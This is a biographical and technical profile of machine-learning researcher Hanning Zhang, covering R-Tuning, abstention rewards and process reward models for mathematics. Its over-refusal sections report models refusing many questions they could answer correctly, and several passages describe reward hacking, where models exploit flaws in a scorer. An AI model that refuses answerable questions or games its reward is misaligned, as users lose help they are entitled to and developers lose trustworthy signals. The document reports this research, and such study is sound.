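# Hanning Zhang: education, research and collaborators

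## Education, posts and collaborators

Hanning Zhang is a machine learning researcher who works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He studied computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), where Tong Zhang, a professor of computer science, advised him. In his best-known work, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) trained models to mark their answers as unsure on questions they could not answer correctly. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NAACL 2024, a major conference on language processing. Since then he has mostly studied how to score a model's output, first solutions to mathematical problems and later computer-checked proofs in physics and long answers drawn from documents.

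Other researchers publish under the same name. Tong Zhang's name among the co-authors is the surest mark of this one's papers.

### Training a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, and Hanning Zhang's work belongs to the later ones. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from a massive body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), as Wu (2025) describes in *Sailing AI by the Stars*. The model gains a broad knowledge of language but may respond to a question with another question. Developers then teach it to answer through instruction tuning, which trains it further on example questions paired with the desired answers. For many tasks nobody can write down the ideal answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from such comparisons to score each answer. In the common Bradley–Terry form,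 which Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) use in *OpenGenAlign*, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the comparisons reflect human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, a checker can often replace the reward model, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* lists this clean signal as one reason reinforcement learning now works for reasoning. A checker leaves less room for reward hacking, in which a model gains a high score by exploiting flaws in the scorer without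 doing the task better, though a carelessly designed checker also has flaws.

### From Hong Kong to Illinois

Zhang studied for his bachelor's degree at HKUST from 2020 to 2024 and spent part of 2023 at UIUC as an exchange student. He graduated with First Class Honors, according to San Miguel (2025) in *Five CS Graduate Students Named 2026 Siebel Scholars*, a notice from UIUC's computing school. On his homepage, *Welcome to Hanning Zhang’s Personal Website*, he also mentions a research internship with Heng Ji, a UIUC professor, on hallucination (when a model states something false or unsupported as fact) and alignment (the broader effort to make models behave as people want). He gives no dates for the internship, but it was probably during his undergraduate years, since San Miguel says he researched hallucination then and Ji is a co-author of R-Tuning, which first appeared in 2023.

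San Miguel mentions a second undergraduate topic, the spread of information on social media. *InfoPattern* (2023), a demonstration system from researchers at UIUC, Stanford and Northwestern, is on the same topic. It detects the political stance of messages and tracks how a claim changes from one online community to another. Zhang doesn't include it in the selected papers on his homepage, which all concern language models.

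In 2024 he began a master's degree in computer science at UIUC under Tong Zhang, on the track that requires a research thesis. In September 2025 the Siebel Scholars programme named him and four other UIUC students to its class of 2026 (Siebel Scholars, 2025). The award pays $35,000 toward the final year of study. By Zhang's count, the class had 76 members worldwide. Deans at the partner universities choose scholars for academic achievement and leadership, so the award reflects his record as a student more than any one paper.

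*OpenGenAlign*, which first appeared in January 2025, states in a footnote that Hanning Zhang did the work during a research internship at NewsBreak, a company that runs a news app. All of his co-authors except Tong Zhang give NewsBreak as their affiliation. Hanning Zhang's homepage lists one internship, "Applied Scientist Intern" in Palo Alto, California, with no employer or dates. The job titles differ, and neither source gives enough detail to tell whether these are the same internship.

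The only source for Hanning Zhang's current position is the alumni list of Tong Zhang's research group, ScaleML Lab, which describes him as a PhD student at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The list is undated but was online by June 2026, so it may describe a place he had accepted but not yet taken up. It gives no department, adviser or starting date. An earlier version of the list, ScaleML Lab's *Our Team*, included him as a master's student in the group. His homepage, last updated on 1 December 2025, said he was a second-year master's student expecting to finish in 2026. *PhysProver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a January paper on formal proofs in physics, still gave his affiliation as UIUC. No master's thesis from 2026 has been found that would date his graduation.

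### The circle around Tong Zhang

Hanning Zhang continued to work with largely the same people after moving from Hong Kong to Illinois. Tong Zhang, who co-authored all eleven selected papers on Hanning Zhang's homepage, was a professor at HKUST before joining UIUC. He had earlier worked at Rutgers University and held research posts at IBM, Yahoo, Baidu and Tencent.

R-Tuning was already a collaboration between HKUST and Illinois. Hanning Zhang shares first authorship with Shizhe Diao and Yong Lin, who were then also at HKUST. A June 2024 notice on *Tong Zhang*, the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's page of news about the professor, credits the paper to Ji, Tong Zhang and three Illinois graduate students, Yangyi Chen, Yi R. Fung and Xingyao Wang. It does not mention Hanning Zhang, whose degree in Hong Kong ended that year.

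Wei Xiong, who later wrote with Hanning Zhang on mathematical reasoning, took the same route a year earlier. ScaleML Lab's *Wei Xiong* lists a master's degree in mathematics from HKUST in 2023, followed by a PhD at UIUC under Tong Zhang and Nan Jiang. Hanze Dong, another frequent co-author, earned a doctorate at HKUST under Tong Zhang. Some of these collaborators also worked together without Hanning Zhang. Under *Rui Pan*, the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's main conferences, lists LMFlow, a software toolkit for fine-tuning that was presented at the same conference as R-Tuning. Its seven authors include Diao, Pan, Dong, Xiong and Tong Zhang.

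The table shows how many of the eleven papers each main collaborator shares with Hanning Zhang and the most recent post the lab lists for each.

| Collaborator | Studied at | Latest post listed by the lab | Shared papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rui Pan | UIUC | PhD student in the lab | 5 |
| Wei Xiong | HKUST, then UIUC | OpenAI | 4 |
| Shizhe Diao | HKUST | NVIDIA | 3 |
| Yong Lin | HKUST | Thinking Machines Lab | 3 |
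| Hanze Dong | HKUST | Microsoft Research | 3 |
| Chenlu Ye | UIUC | PhD student in the lab | 3 |

Lin was a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton before moving to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Dong's personal page lists Salesforce Research as employer, but another source differs, and one of the two is presumably out of date.

Hanning Zhang is the first author of five of the eleven papers: R-Tuning, a reward model for mathematical reasoning, OpenGenAlign, the physics paper, and a report on reinforcement learning published as a blog post. He is one of several equal contributors to three more.

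### Three papers on fine-tuning

Three of the group's joint papers deal with the side effects of fine-tuning, which is further training of a pre-trained model, or with the choice of data. Zhang leads none of them. The ACL Anthology has the abstracts of the first two under *Hanning Zhang*.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (EMNLP 2024) has seventeen authors, with Yong Lin first and Zhang tenth. The alignment tax is the loss of pre-trained abilities that RLHF can cause in a model. Lin and colleagues found a marked loss in OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion weights, and tested a simple remedy, which was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. If a weight was $\theta_0$ before and $\theta_1$ after, the merged model uses $\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_0$, and a developer can choose $\alpha$ to keep more of the old abilities or more of the new behavior. Averaging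 gave a better trade-off between the two than a wide range of competing methods. They then let $\alpha$ vary from layer to layer, which reduced the tax further, and extended the work to Mistral-7B. Both models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is uncertain.

ScaleBiO (ACL 2025) addresses how much each source should count when a developer trains a model on mixed data. Zhang is third of nine authors and one of four equal contributors, with Rui Pan first. Pan and colleagues treat the question as one optimization problem nested inside another. The inner problem is to train the model on a weighted mixture, $\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_iL_i(\theta)$, where $L_i$ is the model's error on source $i$. The outer problem is to find the weights $w$ that make the trained model do best on separate validation data. Most methods for such problems need second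 derivatives, which take a great deal of computation for a large model. ScaleBiO needs only first derivatives, and with a memory-saving training technique it ran on models of about 30 billion parameters. In instruction-following and mathematics, the learned weights did better than uniform sampling and two more elaborate ways of selecting data. Pan and colleagues also prove that the method converges for smooth and strongly convex objectives, but a language model's training error is not convex, so the evidence for using ScaleBiO on language models is experimental.

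The third paper, *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2025), is about models that fit their fine-tuning data too closely and the use of ensembles, or combinations of models, to counter this. Zhang is third of six authors and shares equal credit with Yifan Hao and Xingyuan Pan. The subject is close to that of the alignment tax paper, since averaging the weights of two models is a way to combine them that takes little compute.

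### Views on AI risk and governance

Apart from his papers, Zhang's own pages contain no talks, interviews or essays about AI risk or governance. The only presentation he lists on his homepage is the conference talk for R-Tuning. His Hugging Face account, on a site where researchers share models and data, has model files but no biography.

Zhang describes his two research interests as alignment and reasoning. The papers he lists under alignment cover reducing hallucination, merging models, reweighting training data and building reward models for long answers, all of which concern making a model accurate and useful at a given task. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk often use "alignment" for the question of whether highly capable systems will pursue goals their developers never intended, and Zhang lists no paper devoted to that question.

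## Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning, short for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning, first appeared in November 2023, when Hanning Zhang was still an undergraduate. He is listed first of nine authors and shares equal first authorship with Diao and Lin. Zhang writes on his homepage that six papers out of 2,434, presumably the total number of submissions, won the NAACL award.

### Why instruction tuning encourages guessing

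Zhang and colleagues start from the view that a model gains almost all its factual knowledge in pre-training, while instruction tuning mainly teaches it the form of an answer. Any large set of training questions will include facts outside the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights. Ordinary tuning pushes the model to answer those questions too, so it learns to produce something that looks like an answer. If no training example contains "I don't know", the model doesn't learn to use the phrase. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, an ordinarily tuned model answered New York, but the correct answer was Miami.

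A question like this has a correct answer, which another model might recall, but it is beyond this model's parametric knowledge. Unanswerable questions have no correct answer, such as two from the paper's test data that ask why mice can catch cats and how long a "Leogoteo", an invented animal, lives in the wild. With harmful requests, a model may know the answer but decline for policy reasons. R-Tuning trains a model on gaps in its recall. Its developers also tested it on unanswerable questions, but the work does not cover harmful requests.

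### How the method works

The original model first answers every training question once. Questions it answers correctly go into a "certain" set, $D_1$, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set, $D_0$. Each training example then consists of the question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure of its answer, and a closing phrase, which is "I am sure" for questions in $D_1$ and "I am unsure" for those in $D_0$. Fine-tuning on these examples is standard, except that the training error counts only the answer and the closing phrase.

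The correct answer stays in the text even for uncertain questions, so the main version of R-Tuning, despite the paper's title, gives its best answer and then marks it as sure or unsure. A developer can decide what to do with the unsure answers. A variant, R-Tuning-R, teaches the model to refuse by replacing the answers in $D_0$ with one of sixteen phrases, such as "It is not known". Zhang and colleagues preferred the main version because replacement throws away correct answers that the model could learn from.

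Checking a single answer is a crude test of whether a model knows something. A model that guesses on multiple-choice questions with four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the method will train it to say "I am sure" after each correct guess.

R-Tuning-U, an unsupervised variant, looks at consistency instead. The model answers each question ten times, and the spread of its answers gives an entropy

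$$u=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the ten samples that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers give 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". Sorting the questions this way requires no correct answers, although the training texts still include them. But a model that makes the same mistake ten times has an entropy of zero, so it learns to be sure of that mistake. The cut at one half is also arbitrary, since it is the same for a model that knows most of the answers and one that knows few.

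### Average precision and the main results

Zhang and colleagues use average precision (AP) to measure how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. They rank all the answers by a confidence value that combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure". For each correct answer, they calculate what share of the answers from the top of the list down to that one are correct, and then average those shares.

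Suppose a model gives four answers and three are right. If the wrong one ranks third, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and AP is about 0.92. If the wrong one ranks first, the shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and AP falls to 0.64. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. AP also rises when a model gets more answers right, so a gain in AP isn't always a gain in self-knowledge.

The experiments used nine datasets and three models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which have roughly three, seven and thirteen billion weights. These models are several generations old, so the scores are now useful only for comparing methods. The table gives AP in percent for models tuned on one dataset at a time, with R-Tuning before the slash and ordinary instruction tuning after it. ParaRel contains short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.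 "New" means subject areas absent from the training data.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same areas | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, new areas | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU, same areas | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, new areas | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

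R-Tuning is ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons, but most of the leads are too small to mean much. The large leads are all on LLaMA-13B, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the method improves with scale. But part of the gap comes from the baseline, since ordinary tuning scored lower on the 13B model than on the 7B model in two of the four rows. The smallest model did little better than chance on MMLU, so it had hardly any knowledge to express certainty about.

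R-Tuning-U did better than the main version on ParaRel at every model size, but results on MMLU were mixed. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with an ordinarily tuned model that was asked each test question ten times, with the share of the most common answer taken as its confidence. R-Tuning-U had higher AP and lower calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) in all twelve comparisons. This surprised them, since sampling the test question itself should be more informative than what a model has learned from other questions. They hypothesize that learning to predict uncertainty changes the model's internal states in a way that also helps it answer easy questions. R-Tuning-U is also more practical because it doesn't need ten samples for every question a user asks.

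### Is refusal a general skill?

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of five datasets and evaluated them on a sixth, HaluEval. R-Tuning beat ordinary tuning at all three model sizes, by 1 to 5 points of AP. HaluEval was fairly similar to some of the training data, since it supplies a passage with each question, as HotpotQA in the training mixture does.

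Results on the five training tasks were uneven. For LLaMA-7B, R-Tuning lowered AP on MMLU from 63.88 to 54.19 and on WiCE, a test of whether evidence supports a claim, from 65.47 to 55.02. Across six datasets and three model sizes, it scored below the baseline in six of eighteen comparisons. Its average score was higher at every size, but for LLaMA-7B the difference was only 69.11 to 68.94, and a large gain on HotpotQA offset losses elsewhere. This pattern means that the ability to say "I don't know" was not fully independent of the task.

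On FalseQA, a set of unanswerable questions that contradict common sense, the R-Tuning models refused 87–97% of the time, against 2–18% for ordinarily tuned models that were explicitly told they could refuse. The table's caption attributes the high R-Tuning rates to R-Tuning-R, but a fuller table in the appendix shows that they belong to the main version and that R-Tuning-R refused 98–99% of the time.

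But these tests contain no answerable questions, so a model that marked everything "unsure" would score 100%. One of the sources, SelfAware, also has 2,337 answerable questions that could have served as a control, but Zhang and colleagues used only its 1,032 unanswerable ones.

It is also somewhat unclear what the models learned to recognize. When Zhang and colleagues put the training questions to GPT-3.5, a different and much stronger model, its answers varied more on the "uncertain" questions in thirteen of fifteen comparisons. They conclude that those questions are intrinsically harder. If so, a tuned model may be recognizing questions that are hard for any model, which is useful but falls short of recognizing the limits of its own memory.

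The main limitation the researchers list is that the model can say only "sure" or "unsure", when a number would express its confidence more accurately. They also note that a stricter test of what a model knows would trace each fact back to the pre-training data, which takes a great deal of computation.

### Over-refusal

In the paper's results, R-Tuning-R lost many correct answers by refusing questions. On ParaRel questions from new areas, the LLaMA-7B version answered only 28% and got 70% of those right. It gave a wrong answer to about 9% of all questions, compared with 57% for an ordinarily tuned model, but a right answer to only about 20%, compared with 43%. Before any tuning, the model had answered 34% correctly, and the published figures imply that R-Tuning-R refused almost half of the questions it had answered correctly then.

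Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this over-refusal and trace it to two conflicts in the training data. The static conflict occurs when two questions have nearly the same internal representation in the model, but one is labelled with an answer and the other with "I don't know". The dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, which can make refusal labels fixed beforehand out of date. In one experiment with LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, a short round of training on facts the model could already recall well improved its performance on 69% of the questions it had been likely to get wrong.

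Their baseline replaces answers with "I don't know", so it is closer to R-Tuning-R than to the main version. It also uses four refusal examples for every ordinary one, which probably encourages refusal. Both conflicts also apply to the main version's "unsure" labels, but with those labels the user can still see the answer.

Their remedy, CRaFT, begins with a brief rehearsal that trains the model on questions it answers correctly and confidently. It then discards any "unknown" question on which the model has improved. From the remaining questions, it keeps the known ones with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers, and fine-tunes the original model on them.

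It is doubtful whether this cures over-refusal. On MMLU with LLaMA3-8B, CRaFT cut wrong answers from the baseline's 21.6% to 9.6%, but right answers also fell, from 63.9% to 53.3%. The model refused more often than before. Zhu and colleagues still report a large improvement, from 20.4 to 34.0, on their own Truthful Helpfulness Score. The score works out as

$$P_c-P_w\cdot\frac{P_c^0}{P_w^0},$$

where $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers and the superscript 0 marks the original model. Here the original model gave about two right answers for each wrong one, so every wrong answer cancels two right ones. If it canceled only one, the baseline would score 42.3 and CRaFT 43.7, which is almost a tie. The gain depends largely on how much worse a mistake is than a refusal, and that varies with the use.

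Their objection to AP is harder to rebut when a model can refuse to answer. They compare two models. One answers half the questions correctly and refuses the rest, and the other answers every question correctly. Both have a perfect AP, although the second is plainly more useful.

In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) encountered over-refusal in a related task, where the model must answer from a supplied passage and say so when the passage isn't sufficient. Their method, US-Tuning, has two stages. The first trains the model only to label passages "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". For Llama2-7B this raised accuracy on questions the passage could not answer from 58.3% to 84.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 79.3% to 52.4%. Ordinary question-answering training reversed that drop, but accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to 20.9%. The second stage mixes extra instructions,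 for example about the length or tense of the answer, into the question-answering training so that the model keeps paying attention to instructions in general. The final model scored 79.7% on answerable questions and 93.0% on unanswerable ones, which shows that over-refusal can be avoided, at least when the model answers from a supplied passage.

Li and colleagues also report that R-Tuning does better than US-Tuning on ParaRel and MMLU, where the model answers from memory. Their table labels the scores as average precision, but R-Tuning's figures of 69.54 and 55.56 are identical to R-Tuning-R's accuracy on the 28% and 13% of questions it answered, so the comparison is a poor guide to which method is better.

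### Reasoning models abstain less

Since 2024 developers have increasingly trained models to reason at length before answering. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that such models abstain less often than others when a question has no good answer. Abstaining here includes declining to answer, expressing doubt and pointing out the problem. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including FalseQA, with questions that lack key details, rest on false premises, ask for opinions or concern events after the model's training.

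Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this figure comes from only two pairs of models, but other results in *AbstentionBench* support it. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, a family of open models, through its stages of training and found that abstention fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Letting one reasoning model think for longer raised its accuracy on mathematical problems, but its abstention stayed flat or worsened. Model size, from 8 to 405 billion weights, made almost no difference. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped. Most of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable because of a fault in the question, not a gap in the model's memory, so the results are more relevant to R-Tuning's tests with unanswerable questions than to its central aim.

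Reasoning models seem to fail to abstain partly because they don't act on the problems they notice. In *AbstentionBench*, they often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that such models internally register that a problem is unsolvable. Two training methods aim to close this gap. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) has the model judge whether a question is answerable before solving it, and rewards it for acting on that judgment. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards the model for stopping once it detects that information is missing. This increased abstention, while accuracy on answerable questions stayed stable.

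### Rewards for declining to answer

Zhang and colleagues blamed training examples for models' guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. They want the scoring of the main benchmarks to change, because adding a few more tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

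The same arithmetic applies to rewards in reinforcement learning. TruthRL, a 2025 method, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns $2p-1$ on average, so the model should abstain when $p$ is below 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward for abstaining, $r$, adjustable, which moves the threshold to $(1+r)/2$. For medical questions, a developer could choose $r=0.4$ to set the threshold at 70%. *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The threshold stays at 50%, but the incentive to choose correctly between answering and abstaining is stronger on either side of it.

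Over-refusal is also a problem for these methods, which typically sample several responses to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score highest and are reinforced. *KARL* (2026) describes how a model can then fall into an "abstention trap", where every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal, and the model has no signal to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically. It proposes a fix similar to a 2025 method that has the model state its confidence as a number and rewards it more when the number is accurate. R-Tuning lacked this kind of graded confidence.

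Some tests now penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark of factual questions scored from −100 to 100, where a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. When it launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. On the company's later leaderboard, *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but ranks third with 46.

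## Reward models that score each step of a mathematical argument

R-Tuning labels its training data by comparing the model's own answers with the correct ones. In 2024 Zhang began using the same kind of comparison to train reward models for mathematics.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Training data for an ORM is easy to produce because a developer only has to sample solutions from a model and label each one right or wrong by checking its final answer against the known one. However, bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so the ORM learns to score that solution highly.

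A good PRM would give the crossing-out a low score, locating the mistake. But training a PRM requires a label for every step, and early PRMs relied on human annotators who knew enough mathematics to judge each one. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. A second model, the "completer", finishes the problem several times from each step of a solution. If $k$ of $n$ completions reach the right answer, the step's soft label is $k/n$. Its hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. The PRM learns to predict these labels, so it can score new steps without any completions.

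The labels measure how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. Completions that begin by crossing out the sixes will often arrive at 1/4, so that invalid step gets a good label too. A valid step in a very hard problem may get a zero because the completer never solves the problem from there.

Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and trained on the hard labels. They tested the PRM with best-of-N, in which a model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step. With 256 solutions per problem from LLaMA2-70B, the PRM reached 44.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote among the answers. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems, the gap was smaller, with 93.2% for the PRM and 91.8% for the ORM. Wang and colleagues suggest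 that an ORM is good enough for solutions with few steps.

They also used the PRM for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), rewarding the model after each step instead of once at the end. This raised Mistral-7B's score on the full MATH set of competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, while PPO with an ORM reached 31.3%.

### The math-rm project

Zhang calls himself the main contributor to math-rm, an implementation of the Math-Shepherd method in RLHFlow's open-source repository *RLHF-Reward-Modeling*. The project's suggested citation lists Wei Xiong first and Zhang second. Zhang also describes math-rm as the first open-source recipe for a generative process reward model (PRM), a language model that outputs its rating as the next token. The model takes in a solution one step at a time and outputs a plus or minus sign after each step. The probability of a plus is the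 step's score, and the average of these scores is the solution's score. Wang and colleagues had already trained their PRM to output one of two label tokens, so Zhang's claim is about releasing the data, code, settings and models together.

The training problems came from MATH and GSM8K, about 7,500 from each. Two models, Mistral-7B and Deepseek-7B, wrote 15 solutions per problem, and 16 completions from each step determined its hard label. This produced 273,000 labelled solutions for Mistral and 253,000 for Deepseek. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. Every row but the first uses 1,024 solutions per problem.

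| How the answer was chosen | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH | Deepseek, GSM8K | Deepseek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 77.9 | 28.4 | 83.9 | 42.4 |
| Majority vote | 84.2 | 36.8 | 89.7 | 57.4 |
| ORM trained on the same model's solutions | 90.1 | 43.6 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| PRM trained on the same model's solutions | 92.4 | 46.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| ORM trained on Mistral's solutions | – | – | 90.3 | 54.9 |
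| PRM trained on Mistral's solutions | – | – | 91.9 | 56.9 |

For Mistral, the PRM is clearly the best choice, beating the majority vote on MATH by almost ten points. For Deepseek, the stronger model, the PRM beats the vote on MATH by less than a point, and the PRM trained on Mistral's solutions does slightly worse than the vote. A majority vote needs no reward model, so the 16 completions per step gained very little for Deepseek.

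### How ER-PRM scores a step

A soft label depends on how good the completer is, which is a problem when the reward model is meant to improve the completer itself. A hard label treats one lucky success in sixteen completions the same as sixteen successes. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, which first appeared in December 2024 and was later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, proposes a score between the two. Zhang shares first authorship with Pengcheng Wang.

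The method, ER-PRM, starts from an objective that is common in reinforcement learning for language models. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the model after training, and $r$ the outcome, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the chance of a right answer. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the trained model's completions have moved from those of the starting model. A smaller $\eta$ penalizes this movement more. Developers include such a term because a model that moves too far can lose other abilities or learn to exploit the reward.

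This problem has an exact solution. The best $\pi$ takes the starting model's probability for each completion, multiplies it by $e^{\eta r}$, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting that back into the objective gives the highest value it can reach from a given step, and ER-PRM uses this value as the step's score:

$$r_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\eta r}\right].$$

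The expectation is over completions by the starting model, so calculating the score doesn't require training the better model. The 16 completions used for a soft or hard label are enough. If a fraction $p$ of them are correct, the formula becomes $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln(1-p+pe^{\eta})$.

Suppose 4 of 16 completions are correct. The soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. With $\eta=2$, each correct completion gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times its former weight, which raises the chance of success from 25% to 71%. Subtracting the KL term of 0.23 gives a score of about 0.48. With $\eta=10$, the score is about 0.86.

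| Right completions out of 16 | Soft label | ER-PRM, η = 2 | ER-PRM, η = 10 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |

As $\eta$ approaches zero, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1+\eta r$ and the score approaches $p$, the soft label. When $\eta$ is very large, the score for any $p$ above zero is close to $1+\frac{\ln p}{\eta}$, which approaches the hard label of 1.

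For any fixed $\eta$, the score rises with $p$, so ER-PRM ranks steps in the same order as soft labels and changes only the spacing between their scores. Compared with soft labels, it puts a step with one success in 16 much further from a step with none, and puts steps that usually succeed closer together. Any advantage over soft labels must therefore come from how the reward model learns from this spacing or from how the step scores combine into a score for the whole solution.

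### What ER-PRM gained

The experiments followed the math-rm design, with 15 solutions per problem and 16 completions per step. This gave about 1.5 million step labels per dataset, which implies about 24 million completions. The reward model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper's abstract, the gain over existing PRMs in best-of-N tests was 1% on GSM8K and 2–3% on MATH.

Zhang and his co-authors also used the reward model for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model generates several solutions to each training problem and is trained on those the reward model scores highest. Mistral's score on MATH rose from 28.6% to 32.5 ± 0.4% with ER-PRM and to 31.5 ± 0.5% with a PRM trained on hard labels. Most of the improvement came from using a PRM of either kind. ER-PRM's extra point is about twice either spread, so its advantage is probably real but small.

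The paper reports signs of reward hacking at large N. A larger N makes best-of-N more likely to find a right solution, but also more likely to find a wrong one that the reward model scores far too highly. The math-rm results fit this explanation: when the ORM trained on Deepseek's solutions chose among 1,024 of them, it got 52.4% on MATH, five points less than a majority vote. Majority voting is less vulnerable because an overrated solution counts as only one vote. ER-PRM's gains also transferred less well to stronger models, as in math-rm, where a reward model trained on Mistral's solutions helped little with Deepseek's.

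### A model that checks its own work

Running a separate reward model takes extra computation for every question. In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to solve problems and check its own solutions. If it labels a solution incorrect, it tries again. Xiong, Zhang and Chenlu Ye share first authorship.

Models rarely assess and correct their own solutions unprompted, so the researchers built training examples in pieces. They sampled 50 solutions to each training problem and eight self-assessments of each solution, and kept an assessment that agreed with the known answer. For wrong solutions, they told the model about the error and sampled eight corrections. They also told it that some right solutions were wrong and kept the attempts that still ended with the right answer, which teaches the model not to abandon a right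 answer after wrongly judging it incorrect. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extensive mathematical pre-training, this produced 32,000 fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers.

Despite the name "self-rewarding", the reward in training comes from the known answers. The model's own judgment only determines whether it tries again when it is in use.

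Asking the untrained model to review its work lowered its accuracy on MATH500 from 65.4% to 51.4%, mainly because it changed right answers to wrong ones. After fine-tuning and PPO, the model got 75.8% on its first attempt and 80.2% after revision, and it changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 0.4% of problems. A model trained by PPO to answer once got 79.4%, so self-correction added less than a point on this test. The self-correcting model had a larger lead on harder sets, scoring 43.4% against 39.5% on OlympiadBench and 38.4% against 33.1% on Minerva Math.

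The model often failed to recognize its own errors. On MATH500 it identified 98.6% of its correct solutions as correct but only 47.6% of its wrong ones as wrong, and on Minerva Math it identified only 32.4% of the wrong ones. It corrected about a fifth of its wrong first attempts on MATH500. In an experiment with a Llama model, revision raised accuracy on MATH from 37.1% to 40.3% when the model judged its own answers, and to 46.8% when the researchers supplied perfect judgments. A separate outcome reward model was better at catching errors, but the system that used it scored slightly lower, at 39.2%.

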